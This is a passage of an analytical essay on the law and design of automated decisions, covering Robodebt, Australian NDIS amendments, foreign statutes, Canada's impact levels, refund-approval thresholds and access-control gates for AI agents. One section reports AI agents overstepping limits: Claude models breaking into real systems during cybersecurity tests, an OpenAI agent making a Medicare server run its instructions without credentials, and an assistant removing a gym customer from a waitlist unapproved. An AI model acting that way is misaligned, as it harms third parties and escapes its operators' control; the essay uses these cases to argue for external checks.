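In 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million on 470,000 debts. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In July 2023 the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), estimated that dealing with the injustice cost taxpayers about A$2 billion.

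An officer who raised the same debts by hand, on the same evidence, would have acted just as unlawfully. Automation multiplied the mistake and removed the phone call to the employer that would have caught it. The mismatch between the two sets of records was a good reason to ask an employer for the payslips, but the government used it as a finding about what the person had earned. Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar error when its software inferred fraud.

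Robodebt had a legal provision for automated decisions, because Australian social security law has let the department's Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions since 2001. A provision like that establishes who made the decision, but it doesn't provide the evidence the decision needs.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) sets out the Royal Commission's two recommendations about automation. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government should consider legislating for a consistent legal framework. Where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, the agency's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power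 to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical quality, fairness and ease of use. Both recommendations use the word "consider", so the government could accept them without promising a law.

### Statutes that authorise a program to decide

Most countries that have addressed the legal power to make automated decisions have done so by statute. Australia has legislated piecemeal. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of federal primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in areas such as migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' benefits. Some only grant the authority, while more recent ones add safeguards.

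Government lawyers now treat such a provision as necessary. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which the office that drafts Australia's federal bills updated in March, a system that makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The legislation must also name a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The usual method is a clause attributing the program's decision to that person. (The same guidance then allows an agency with its own legal personality to be the "person", which rather weakens the point of naming one.)

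These attribution clauses answer the sub-delegation objection, because in law the named person made the decision. They also make *Carltona* unnecessary and remove the *Pintarich* problem of the missing mental process. The claimant keeps the right to challenge the result, because a decision by the Secretary is open to review in the usual way.

Treating the program's output as the Secretary's own doesn't make the Secretary think about the case. If a statute requires the Secretary to weigh a person's circumstances, this leaves open whether anybody, or anything, weighed them. OPC warns agencies that parliamentary committees will look for this problem, in which a system fetters a discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria" to cases that need individual attention.

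In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether they are met, such as an examiner has in marking an essay. If an authority uses automation, the Act also requires it to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the automated process would miss. This amounts to Lord Reid's duty to listen.

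Other statutes can depart from the German exclusion because it is set out in an ordinary statute. The social security code, for example, allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not mention discretion.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law allowing administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm, subject to safeguards. The official body responsible must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval. A model that engineers train once and then freeze might satisfy the restriction on self-revision, but it would still have trouble with the explanation requirement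 if nobody could explain its result in detail.

Finland passed a law on automated decisions in 2023, after parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had criticised their weak legal basis. Such decisions were already common in taxation. An authority may now automate a decision if the case raises nothing that needs individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. People must write the program's rules in advance, based on the applicable law. Someone who receives an automated decision must generally be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct it, unless the decision gave them everything they asked for.

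Finland's test for whether a decision can be automated applies to each case, whereas Germany's applies to the legal power as a whole. A Finnish authority can therefore automate the easy applications under a provision and pass the difficult ones to officials. In Germany, section 35a rules out full automation for every application under a provision that leaves any discretion. The Finnish approach seems better, as long as the authority can tell which applications are easy. All three countries want someone to settle the rules before the program applies them.

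### Automating discretion in Australia's disability scheme

As written, the 2026 NDIS amendments go further than any of these laws. Parliament passed them on 19 August and the Governor-General signed them the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing memorandum describes the automation provisions as they stood after the House of Representatives amended them. The Senate then changed the bill again, but the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no changes to those provisions.

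The provisions let the agency's chief executive arrange in writing for computer programs to act under specified sections of the Act, and they treat each action as the chief executive's own. The sections cover payments, claims, price limits and the contents of plans made under the older planning rules. The minister can add others by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. A program's action may involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues, of UTS's Human Technology Institute, knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let a program exercise discretion.

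The provisions then greatly restrict the power they seem to grant. Before a program makes an evaluative determination, the chief executive must publish a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. A program must be able to establish objectively whether each circumstance exists. In the memorandum's example, circumstances A to D always lead to "yes", E to H always lead to "no", and any other case goes to a person. For instance, a program might approve a cheap piece of equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

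So the government is right that the program makes no free-ranging judgements, and the design is close to Finland's. But the word "always" turns a discretion into a fixed rule for the listed circumstances, which the fettering doctrine forbids unless a statute allows it, as this one does. An "always yes" rule harms no claimant, whereas under an "always no" rule, someone with something new to say is refused first and heard later, if at all. Brennan and colleagues therefore proposed, sensibly, to ban automating discretion except where it clearly benefits the person affected.

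Deciding whether to accept a late claim can require judgement, though the memorandum treats the time limit as something a program can check objectively. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) notes that the bill, as introduced, cut the limit from two years to 90 days and allowed late claims in exceptional circumstances. A program can count the days, but it can't judge whether four weeks in hospital was exceptional. An instrument that rejects every claim after 90 days removes an exception that Parliament wrote. To be lawful, the instrument has to require a person to decide any late claim that offers a reason.

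The scope of the provisions is also uncertain. According to the memorandum, the section on older plans is included to sort supports into consistent groups, but the Parliamentary Library read the bill as allowing automated approval of those plans. The minister's power to add sections has few limits, since for evaluative decisions the minister need only be satisfied that automation is "appropriate". The government is already considering whether to automate decisions on applicants' age and residency, according to the memorandum.

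The amendments do not require authorisation for a program that only recommends an outcome. Brennan and colleagues describe a planned assessment tool, I-CAN version 6, whose results staff could not change, although they could ask for a new assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency had said the tool was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. If that description were accepted, the tool could determine a person's funding without any of the new safeguards, even though its output would be a decision under the tests in the previous section.

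The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could validly do, but failing to do so doesn't invalidate the program's decisions. The memorandum justifies this by the disruption that would follow if thousands of payments a day became legally doubtful, and adds that a decision may still be invalid for other reasons. A second Robodebt would therefore still be unlawful under these provisions, but a claimant couldn't win simply by showing that the agency had never tested the software.

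If a program gets a decision wrong, only the chief executive can use the new power to substitute a better one, and the chief executive can't delegate that power. Santow and Sacher argued in June that the bill removed the regular internal review by a more senior officer. The government disputes this. Its memorandum says existing review rights continue, and the provisions state that the power to substitute does not limit those rights.

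Lawmakers can also avoid the argument by abolishing the discretion. Falck argues in *The NDIS Transformation from Discretion to Rules* that the scheme's 2024 reforms did this, turning flexible policy into binding rules to limit the effect of court and tribunal decisions. A program can apply such rules without fettering any discretion. The drawback, in Falck's account, is that the law then bars the scheme from considering a participant's needs as a whole, though precise rules are also easier to challenge in court.

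The government's concessions on automation were small. Under an amendment of 1 July, the chief executive must publish a proposed instrument seven days before making it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) also announced an independent review of all the changes, to be held in 2029.

On 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the NDIS amendments became law, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that takes the opposite approach to discretion. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a parliamentary tracking site, describes a general bar on automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. It also lists risk assessments before automation, a public register of systems, and audits by the Commonwealth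 Ombudsman. The bill would regulate powers to automate that other laws grant, without creating new ones. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) also describes mandatory human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. Chaney pointed to the aged care algorithm, whose results assessors could not change, as proof that fixing one system at a time does not work.

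According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney's bill would put recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 into law. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support, and the government has its own plan. It has asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. The article also cites a regulator's finding that only 4 of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. People who don't know that a program decided their case are unlikely to ask where its legal power came from.

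### Machine learning and delegation in the United States

A legal instrument that lists circumstances and outcomes leaves little room for machine learning, because a machine-learning program derives its own rule from past cases. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), argued that American agencies could use machine learning within existing delegation doctrine, even for some decisions that no official reviews.

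Congress may give an agency power as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A learning algorithm needs an objective function, a formula for what it should maximise or minimise, so an agency that uses an algorithm has to state its goal more exactly than most statutes do. American courts are also wary of laws that give public power to private parties with interests of their own. In *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. An algorithm has no business interests of its own, and officials choose its goal and its data and can switch it off, so Coglianese and Lehr regarded it as more like a measuring instrument than a delegate.

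More recent case law helps agencies somewhat. In *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the intelligible-principle test. It also allowed a private company to calculate the figures behind a telecommunications charge, because the agency retained the final decision. An agency could make the same argument if it truly controls its algorithm, but would find it harder if it approves whatever the algorithm produces.

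Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron replied in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can use judgement, so an agency that hands its judgement to software weakens the case for its own power. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), had already questioned how much officials really choose. Agencies often buy their systems, and a supplier's design choices can then set public policy without the usual public process.

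An objective function can also be exact and still set the wrong goal. Suppose the benefits office trains a model on ten years of disability claims to match past decisions as often as possible. Matching past decisions is an intelligible principle, but it isn't the one in the statute, which is to pay people who are unable to work. If officers wrongly refused people whose illness comes and goes, the model will score well by refusing them too.

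Coglianese and Lehr have a good answer to the constitutional objection that no legislature could let an agency use such a system. But an agency still has to show that its own statute permits this use, given the official the statute names and the grounds it sets for a decision. Robodebt used an exact formula, but it failed because the law required debts to be based on what people had earned in each fortnight.

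## Choosing how far an output may act alone

The legal power to automate a decision does not settle how much of it the software should handle alone. The refund agent could suggest a refund and leave the rest to an employee, prepare the payment for her approval, make the payment and report it to her afterwards, or make it without reporting it. Each arrangement gives the same output a different grade of authority, and the cheaper ones usually leave people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Regulators have built several schemes for choosing a grade, which differ mainly in what they measure.

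### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government sorts its systems into four levels under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The government last amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American AI-risk guidance to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

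Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 institutions. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers a system if an officer sees its score, recommendation or summary while deciding, even if the officer makes the final decision. Departments therefore can't avoid the Directive by adding a reviewer. Software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, is exempt. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt because of its founding statute, which is a large gap given how many decisions it makes about people's money.

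A department finds its system's level by filling in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final result.

The table combines the current score ranges with the duties in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for the 2025 amendments. An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a programme, a deputy head runs the whole department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

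| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Role of people | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Minor, brief, easily reversible | Check quality and can override; the system may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Same as Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, possibly ongoing | Review the system's results and make the final decision | Deputy head |
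| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | Same as Level III | Treasury Board |

The human role changes only between Levels II and III, but the other steps bring different duties. From Level II, for example, a qualified expert must review the system and people who are refused must receive individual reasons. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It required no sign-off for the two lower levels and did not mention overrides, so the draft made somebody senior answerable even for systems that decide alone.

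The levels are described in terms of impact, but the score also depends heavily on other factors. Of the 169 possible risk points, 52 come from questions about impact, 8 from the type of decision and 55 from data. A system with all 60 points for impact and decision type, and none for anything else, would score 36 per cent and fall in Level II. Severe impact alone therefore can't bring a system up to Level III, where a human has to decide, although a system with grave effects will normally also get points for using personal data.

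Mitigation can also move a system across the boundary. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from the system's risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 80.75 points, or 48 per cent, which puts it at Level II. The system may then refuse people without an official making the decision, although a refusal harms them just as much as before.

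The treatment of missing answers is harder to defend. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never investigated how long a wrong refusal lasts can thus score lower than one that has found it lasts for years. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would give departments a reason to find out.

Some systems received low grades under earlier versions of the tool. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning system that prioritises claims work scored 30 points, placing it at Level I, with no peer review or direct human involvement required. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* placed an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of government pay cases at Level II while it was still in design. These grades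 may well be right, but the order of a queue can matter a great deal to someone waiting for money, so the department should check how long the claims at the bottom wait.

### Medical software: informing, driving, deciding

*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, grades software by how serious the patient's condition is and what role the output plays in care. An output "informs" care if nobody will act on it immediately or in the near term. It "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by triage. In the highest of the three roles, staff use the output to treat or diagnose, and act on it immediately or soon afterwards.

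| Patient's condition | Output informs | Output drives | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Category IV, the highest category, includes software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan. Software that uses the same scan only to move the patient up a radiologist's queue would be in Category III, even if its model and accuracy were identical.

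This scheme fits the idea of an action-bearing output better than Canada's does, because the grade rises with the output's influence on the action. But it relies on the manufacturer's statement of intended use, which may not match how a hospital's doctors treat the output. The departure rate would help show a mismatch, but only the hospital has the records to calculate it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first separates decision-support software that is a medical device from software that is not. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently,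 so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this, saying it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is reasonable, since adding bad options to a list gives a doctor no more freedom. But it makes the doctor's independent review more important. A doctor with eight minutes for each patient may never open the available explanation, in which case the exempt software determines the treatment.

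### Grading agents action by action

A benefits system makes much the same decision thousands of times, so one level of autonomy for the whole system can work. But an AI agent may look up an order, email the customer and send her money within a minute. A level strict enough for the payment would make the lookup far too slow.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, developed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, addresses this problem. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it on 22 January. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 20 May update that added case studies and guidance on multi-agent systems.

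Organisations that follow the framework assess the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions, its autonomy and the complexity of its task. They then limit its autonomy and choose when a human must approve an action. Conventus Law notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, this approach produces no score, so two companies could assess the same agent and choose different checkpoints. That is tolerable for a retailer, which knows its own products and bears most of the loss from errors, but in a public body it would leave too much discretion to the department that wants to automate.

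Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* summarises a case study of an organisation where approvers receive plain-English explanations of complex commands. The organisation also monitors commands as they arrive, and a suspicious command needs human approval even if somebody approved it in advance. The agent's authority can therefore shrink during a task when circumstances no longer match those the approver had in mind. A Canadian department, by comparison, reassesses a system on a schedule and when its functions or scope change.

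*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives advice when asked. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or reaches a risky step. An observer watches and can stop the agent. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still run at the operator level.

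The user of the refund agent, which pays up to £200 alone and asks an employee about anything larger, is an approver. The scale is useful for describing this arrangement, but it can't be used to judge whether £200 is the right limit. It also covers only the agent's user. In the benefits office, the user is an official, and the claimant whose payments the software reduces has no role at any of the five levels.

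### A threshold for routine payments

For routine payments, the operator can calculate how confident the agent must be to act alone. Four quantities are enough:

- p is the calibrated chance that the company owes the refund. "Calibrated" means that, of all the claims given a chance of 0.95, the company really owes 95 per cent.
- L is the loss the company can't recover if it pays a refund it doesn't owe.
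- c is the cost of having a person review the claim.
- e is the chance that a reviewed claim still ends in a wrong payment.

If the agent pays alone, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If a person reviews the claim first, the company spends c and still has an expected loss of e × L. The agent should therefore pay alone when

(1 − p) × L < c + e × L

which is the same as

p > 1 − e − c/L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a retailer spends $3 on each review and 1 per cent of reviewed claims end in a wrong payment. For a $60 refund, c/L is 0.05, so the agent may pay without review if p is above 0.94. For a $2,000 refund, c/L is 0.0015, so p must be above 0.9885.

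If the retailer can recover 90 per cent of a wrong $60 payment, perhaps because it pays in store credit that it can cancel, L falls to $6 and any p above 0.49 is enough. The agent would then pay some claims that are slightly more likely to be false than true, but even at p = 0.49 the expected loss is $3.06, the same as the total cost of review. In this example, making payments reversible reduces the need for review more than any plausible improvement in the model could.

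Using a fixed e is a problem for large refunds because it implies that the reviewer misses most of the bad claims. A reviewer can make a wrong payment only if the claim is bad, so e can't exceed 1 − p. At the $2,000 threshold, 1.15 per cent of claims are bad, so an e of 1 per cent means the reviewer misses 87 per cent of them. At the $60 threshold, the same e means the reviewer misses about 17 per cent of bad claims.

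A more realistic assumption is that the reviewer misses the same share of bad claims, m, at every level of confidence. The agent should then pay without review when (1 − p) × (1 − m) × L < c. If m is one in six, the threshold for a $60 claim remains 0.94, but the threshold for a $2,000 claim rises from 0.9885 to 0.9982.

Few retailers could check a probability that precisely. If they audited 1,000 claims at that threshold, they would expect about two bad ones, and finding none or four wouldn't be surprising. The sensible policy is to review every $2,000 refund, since a review costs 0.15 per cent of the payment. The threshold can stay for small refunds, where retailers have enough cases to check it.

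### Where the threshold gives bad answers

The calculation needs the actual probability that a claim is owed, which may differ from the confidence a model reports. Suppose the agent reports 0.97 for a group of $60 claims, but the retailer owes only 90 per cent of them. The agent pays them all, at an expected loss of $6 per claim, when review would have cost a total of $3.60 per claim. Over 10,000 claims, the mistake costs an extra $24,000. To detect it, the retailer has to send a random sample of claims to reviewers even when the agent is confident, and compare the reported probabilities with the results.

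Calibration can also fail after launch. With these figures, the rule lets the agent pay any claim with an L below about $3.03, even if p is zero. Customers who notice that small claims always succeed will make more of them, including false ones. Estimates of p based on the retailer's old data on honest customers will then be too high for the new claims.

The retailer applies the rule to one claim at a time, so the rule doesn't account for errors that many claims share. Take 10,000 refunds of $60, each with p = 0.96. If errors are independent, about 400 payments will be wrong, costing roughly $24,000, and the total will rarely be far from that. But suppose the 4 per cent is the chance that somebody has loaded the wrong returns policy, which would make all 10,000 payments wrong. The expected loss is still $24,000, but the retailer now has a 4 per cent chance of losing $600,000. The threshold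 is the same in both cases, so the retailer also needs a cap on total payments. The random sample also helps, because a few reviews would reveal a wrong policy.

The rule also gives a bad answer when the operator counts only its own losses. In the simplified Robodebt example, averaging produced a false debt of A$6,630. Suppose a call to the employer costs the benefits office A$30, e is again 1 per cent, and handling the complaint about a wrong demand costs the office A$20. Let p be the chance that the claimant owes the debt. If L is the office's A$20, review always costs more than it saves, so under the rule the software should send the demand even if p is zero. If L is the claimant's A$6,630, the software should send the demand without review only if p is above about 0.985, and averaged income alone could not justify a p that high.

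Counting the claimant's money in L corrects that calculation, but some losses have no defensible price. Suppose an immigration agency valued a wrongful detention at $1 million, review cost $500, and one reviewed case in 1,000 still went wrong. The rule would let software detain people without review whenever p was above 0.9985. At that threshold, 15 of every 10,000 people detained would be held by mistake, without an official having heard them first. A higher price for detention would raise the threshold, but at any finite price the rule would still drop human review if review cost enough.

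A person with a right to be heard keeps that right even if the program is usually correct about other people. A hearing helps to catch errors, but it also obliges an official to give reasons to the person affected and to answer for them, and this obligation remains just as important when the output is more likely to be correct.

In Britain, a confidence threshold can change a person's legal rights. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses the UK's 2025 data-protection reforms, under which the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" now applies only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose a lender's software refuses applicants on its own when its confidence score is high, and sends uncertain cases to an officer who reviews them meaningfully. An applicant the software refuses has that right, but one the officer refuses does not, even if the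 same score influenced both refusals.

### Why public bodies grade by impact

If rights limit what an agency may do to improve its expected results, then a public-law scheme has to grade a decision by what it could do to a person and whether anyone could undo it, before considering accuracy. Canada's level descriptions do this: at Level III, a human must make the final decision even if the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The scoring rules follow the principle less closely, since a department can earn the 15 per cent deduction through measures that leave the impact unchanged.

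EDPS (2026), a checklist from the EU institutions' data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, also ties the strength of human oversight to the risk for individuals and society. Processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk needs "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight, while lower-risk uses may justify lighter arrangements.

Grading by impact is also practical. A department can tell from the statute, before it builds the system, that a refusal will stop somebody's income. It can't know the error rate until the system has handled real cases, and by then the errors have already hurt people. The department also usually measures accuracy itself, often against past decisions, so an accuracy grade would be easy to inflate.

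Requiring a person to make the final decision is slower, and that person may be less accurate than the software or may simply agree with it. Where the software is much better than the official, leaving the decision to the official will produce more wrong decisions. This objection is strong when the decision is to grant something. It is weaker for refusals, debts and penalties, because the human decision also gives the claimant somebody who must listen, provided that the official has the time and power to disagree.

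Impact sets the most that the system may do alone, but accuracy still matters within that limit. The benefits office could treat the steps in one case differently. Its software could, without review, write to a claimant about a mismatch in her records and ask for payslips, provided that she loses nothing by not answering. It could also pay her £80 in arrears without review if its calibrated confidence passes a threshold and the law allows automated payment. If the payslips suggest that she was overpaid by £1,400, the software could prepare the calculation, but an official would decide whether she owes the money, however high the software's confidence.

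## Checking each action before it takes effect

Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent pay up to $200 per order without approval. The easiest way to apply that limit is to write "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions, but the payment system doesn't check refunds against those instructions. If the agent breaks the rule once in 2,000 refunds and handles 10,000 a month, about five refunds a month will exceed the limit.

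A model's instructions can also be wrong about its environment. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Blocking the network connection would have kept the models out of those systems regardless of what they believed.

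In another 2026 case, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The model read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

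Whether this was a hack is disputed. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may only have followed the site's directions. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs at that point. OpenAI's email makes the innocent explanation harder to accept, since people who only follow a link don't usually create files on the server. In either case, the server carried out an outsider's request without checking whether the outsider was authorized to make it.

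OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI could have restricted which sites the agent could reach. Services Australia could have made the server refuse such requests, which would have been more useful because that check also works against people and agents that OpenAI doesn't control.

ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, discusses an AI assistant that ABC News had reported on the day before. The assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. The agency reasonably presents this as a case of misaligned goals, but a booking system that let members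 change only their own places would have blocked the removal, however the assistant understood its task.

### Rules from computer security

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed several rules for building such checks that engineers still use. Least privilege means that each program gets only the access its job requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and request refunds, but it doesn't need the key to the company's payment account. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to everything it protects. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses any access that no rule permits.

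Default refusal is most useful when circumstances change. Suppose the retailer starts selling gift cards. If the gate blocks only the refunds on a forbidden list, the agent can refund cards that customers have already spent until somebody thinks to forbid it. A gate that allows only listed refunds will refuse all gift card refunds until somebody writes a rule for them. Some honest customers will have to wait for that rule, but the retailer will hear from them quickly, whereas customers who receive money they weren't owed are unlikely to report it.

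James Anderson described a component that does this checking, the reference monitor, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It must resist tampering, check every relevant access, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. A language model doesn't meet the last condition. A retailer can still have a second model review the refund agent's requests, which may catch many errors, but the component with the final power to refuse should be ordinary code that somebody has read.

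Most access-control systems also separate deciding on a request from enforcing the decision. A decision service compares the request with the policy and returns "allow" or "refuse", and an enforcement point at the executing system acts on the answer. One policy can then govern refunds, gift cards and store credit, even if three different programs pay them out. The separation fails if the agent holds the payment key, because it can pay even after the decision service refuses. The retailer has to move the key from the agent to a payment service that pays only when it receives an "allow".

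Least privilege is the hardest of these rules to apply to an agent, because an agent often works out what access it needs during the task. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It raises open questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents, rather than a set of rules.

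One way to ease the problem is to give the agent less permission in advance. Nobody knows in the morning which refunds the agent will need to make that day, but by the time it proposes one, the order, amount and payee are known. The gate can then permit only that refund.

### Permission for one payment

EU law already requires a check on each payment for many online purchases. Under technical standards that have applied since September 2019, a customer who pays an online bookshop €80 must normally confirm the payment with at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The confirmation produces an authentication code specific to that amount and that bookshop. The bank must show the customer both details, may accept the code only once, and must treat it as invalid if either detail changes. Because of this requirement, known as dynamic linking, a thief who intercepts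 the code can't use it to send €80 to another account or €800 to the bookshop.

The rule lets banks skip the confirmation for payees the customer has put on a trusted list, and for remote payments of up to €30 until those payments reach a limit on their total value or number. A retailer faces much the same trade-off when it decides which refunds to review.

The code proves only that the customer agreed to the payment. If a fraudster posing as a builder persuades a customer to pay a false invoice, the bank shows the right amount and the fraudster's real account, the customer confirms, and the bank sends the money. Dynamic linking guards against changes made after the approval, so it can't stop a payment that the customer was tricked into approving.

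Shopping agents complicate this because the customer may be away when the agent finds a bargain. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, handles this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the customer has authorised. If the customer is present, she signs a cart mandate for specific goods at a specific price from a specific merchant. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that sets conditions such as the type of product, maximum price and deadline.

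A cart mandate works much like the European code. An intent mandate leaves the agent a choice, so its safety depends on how narrowly the customer writes it. "Two tickets for Saturday's concert, under $150 each" lets the agent buy two seats behind a pillar. Her signature would prove that she authorised tickets at that price, which helps the merchant if she disputes the charge but doesn't protect her from bad seats. She is better protected if the agent finds the seats and then asks her to sign the cart, though this means waking her if she is asleep.

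### One grant for one exact action

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends permission for a single action beyond payments to other high-risk actions, such as deploying software or disclosing data. All the authors work for Chengdu Havenlon, a Chinese security company. Their design combines existing mechanisms, and they don't claim to have invented a new one. It specifies exactly what each step must verify.

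The design starts from a structured statement of intent, which records who wants something done, why, and within what limits. The agent then proposes one complete action. "Refund one of this customer's three orders" is not complete, because the agent could still choose which order to refund after the gate approved the action. The gate puts the action into a standard format and calculates a digest from it, a short string that in practice changes if any field changes. The digest identifies the action for the rest of the process.

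The gate approves the action only if all of the following hold:

- The action is complete and in the correct format.
- It falls within the statement of intent.
- The root policy permits it.
- The operational policy permits it.
- Every item of evidence that either policy requires is valid.

The root policy contains the organisation's fixed limits, and the operational policy contains day-to-day rules that a department can change. Evidence can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence. Only valid evidence counts, so a failed database query has the same effect on the request as a query that returns "no".

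An operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any. If K is the root policy, P the operational policy and ∅ an empty one, then

Allowed(K, P) ⊆ Allowed(K, ∅).

Any action that passes both policies also passes the root policy, so a second policy can only narrow what the root policy allows. This is the attenuation rule applied to policies. If the finance department sets a limit of $200 in the root policy, customer service can lower it to $150 during a sale but can't raise it to $300. The guarantee depends on who can edit the root policy, so the agent, at least, should not be able to edit it.

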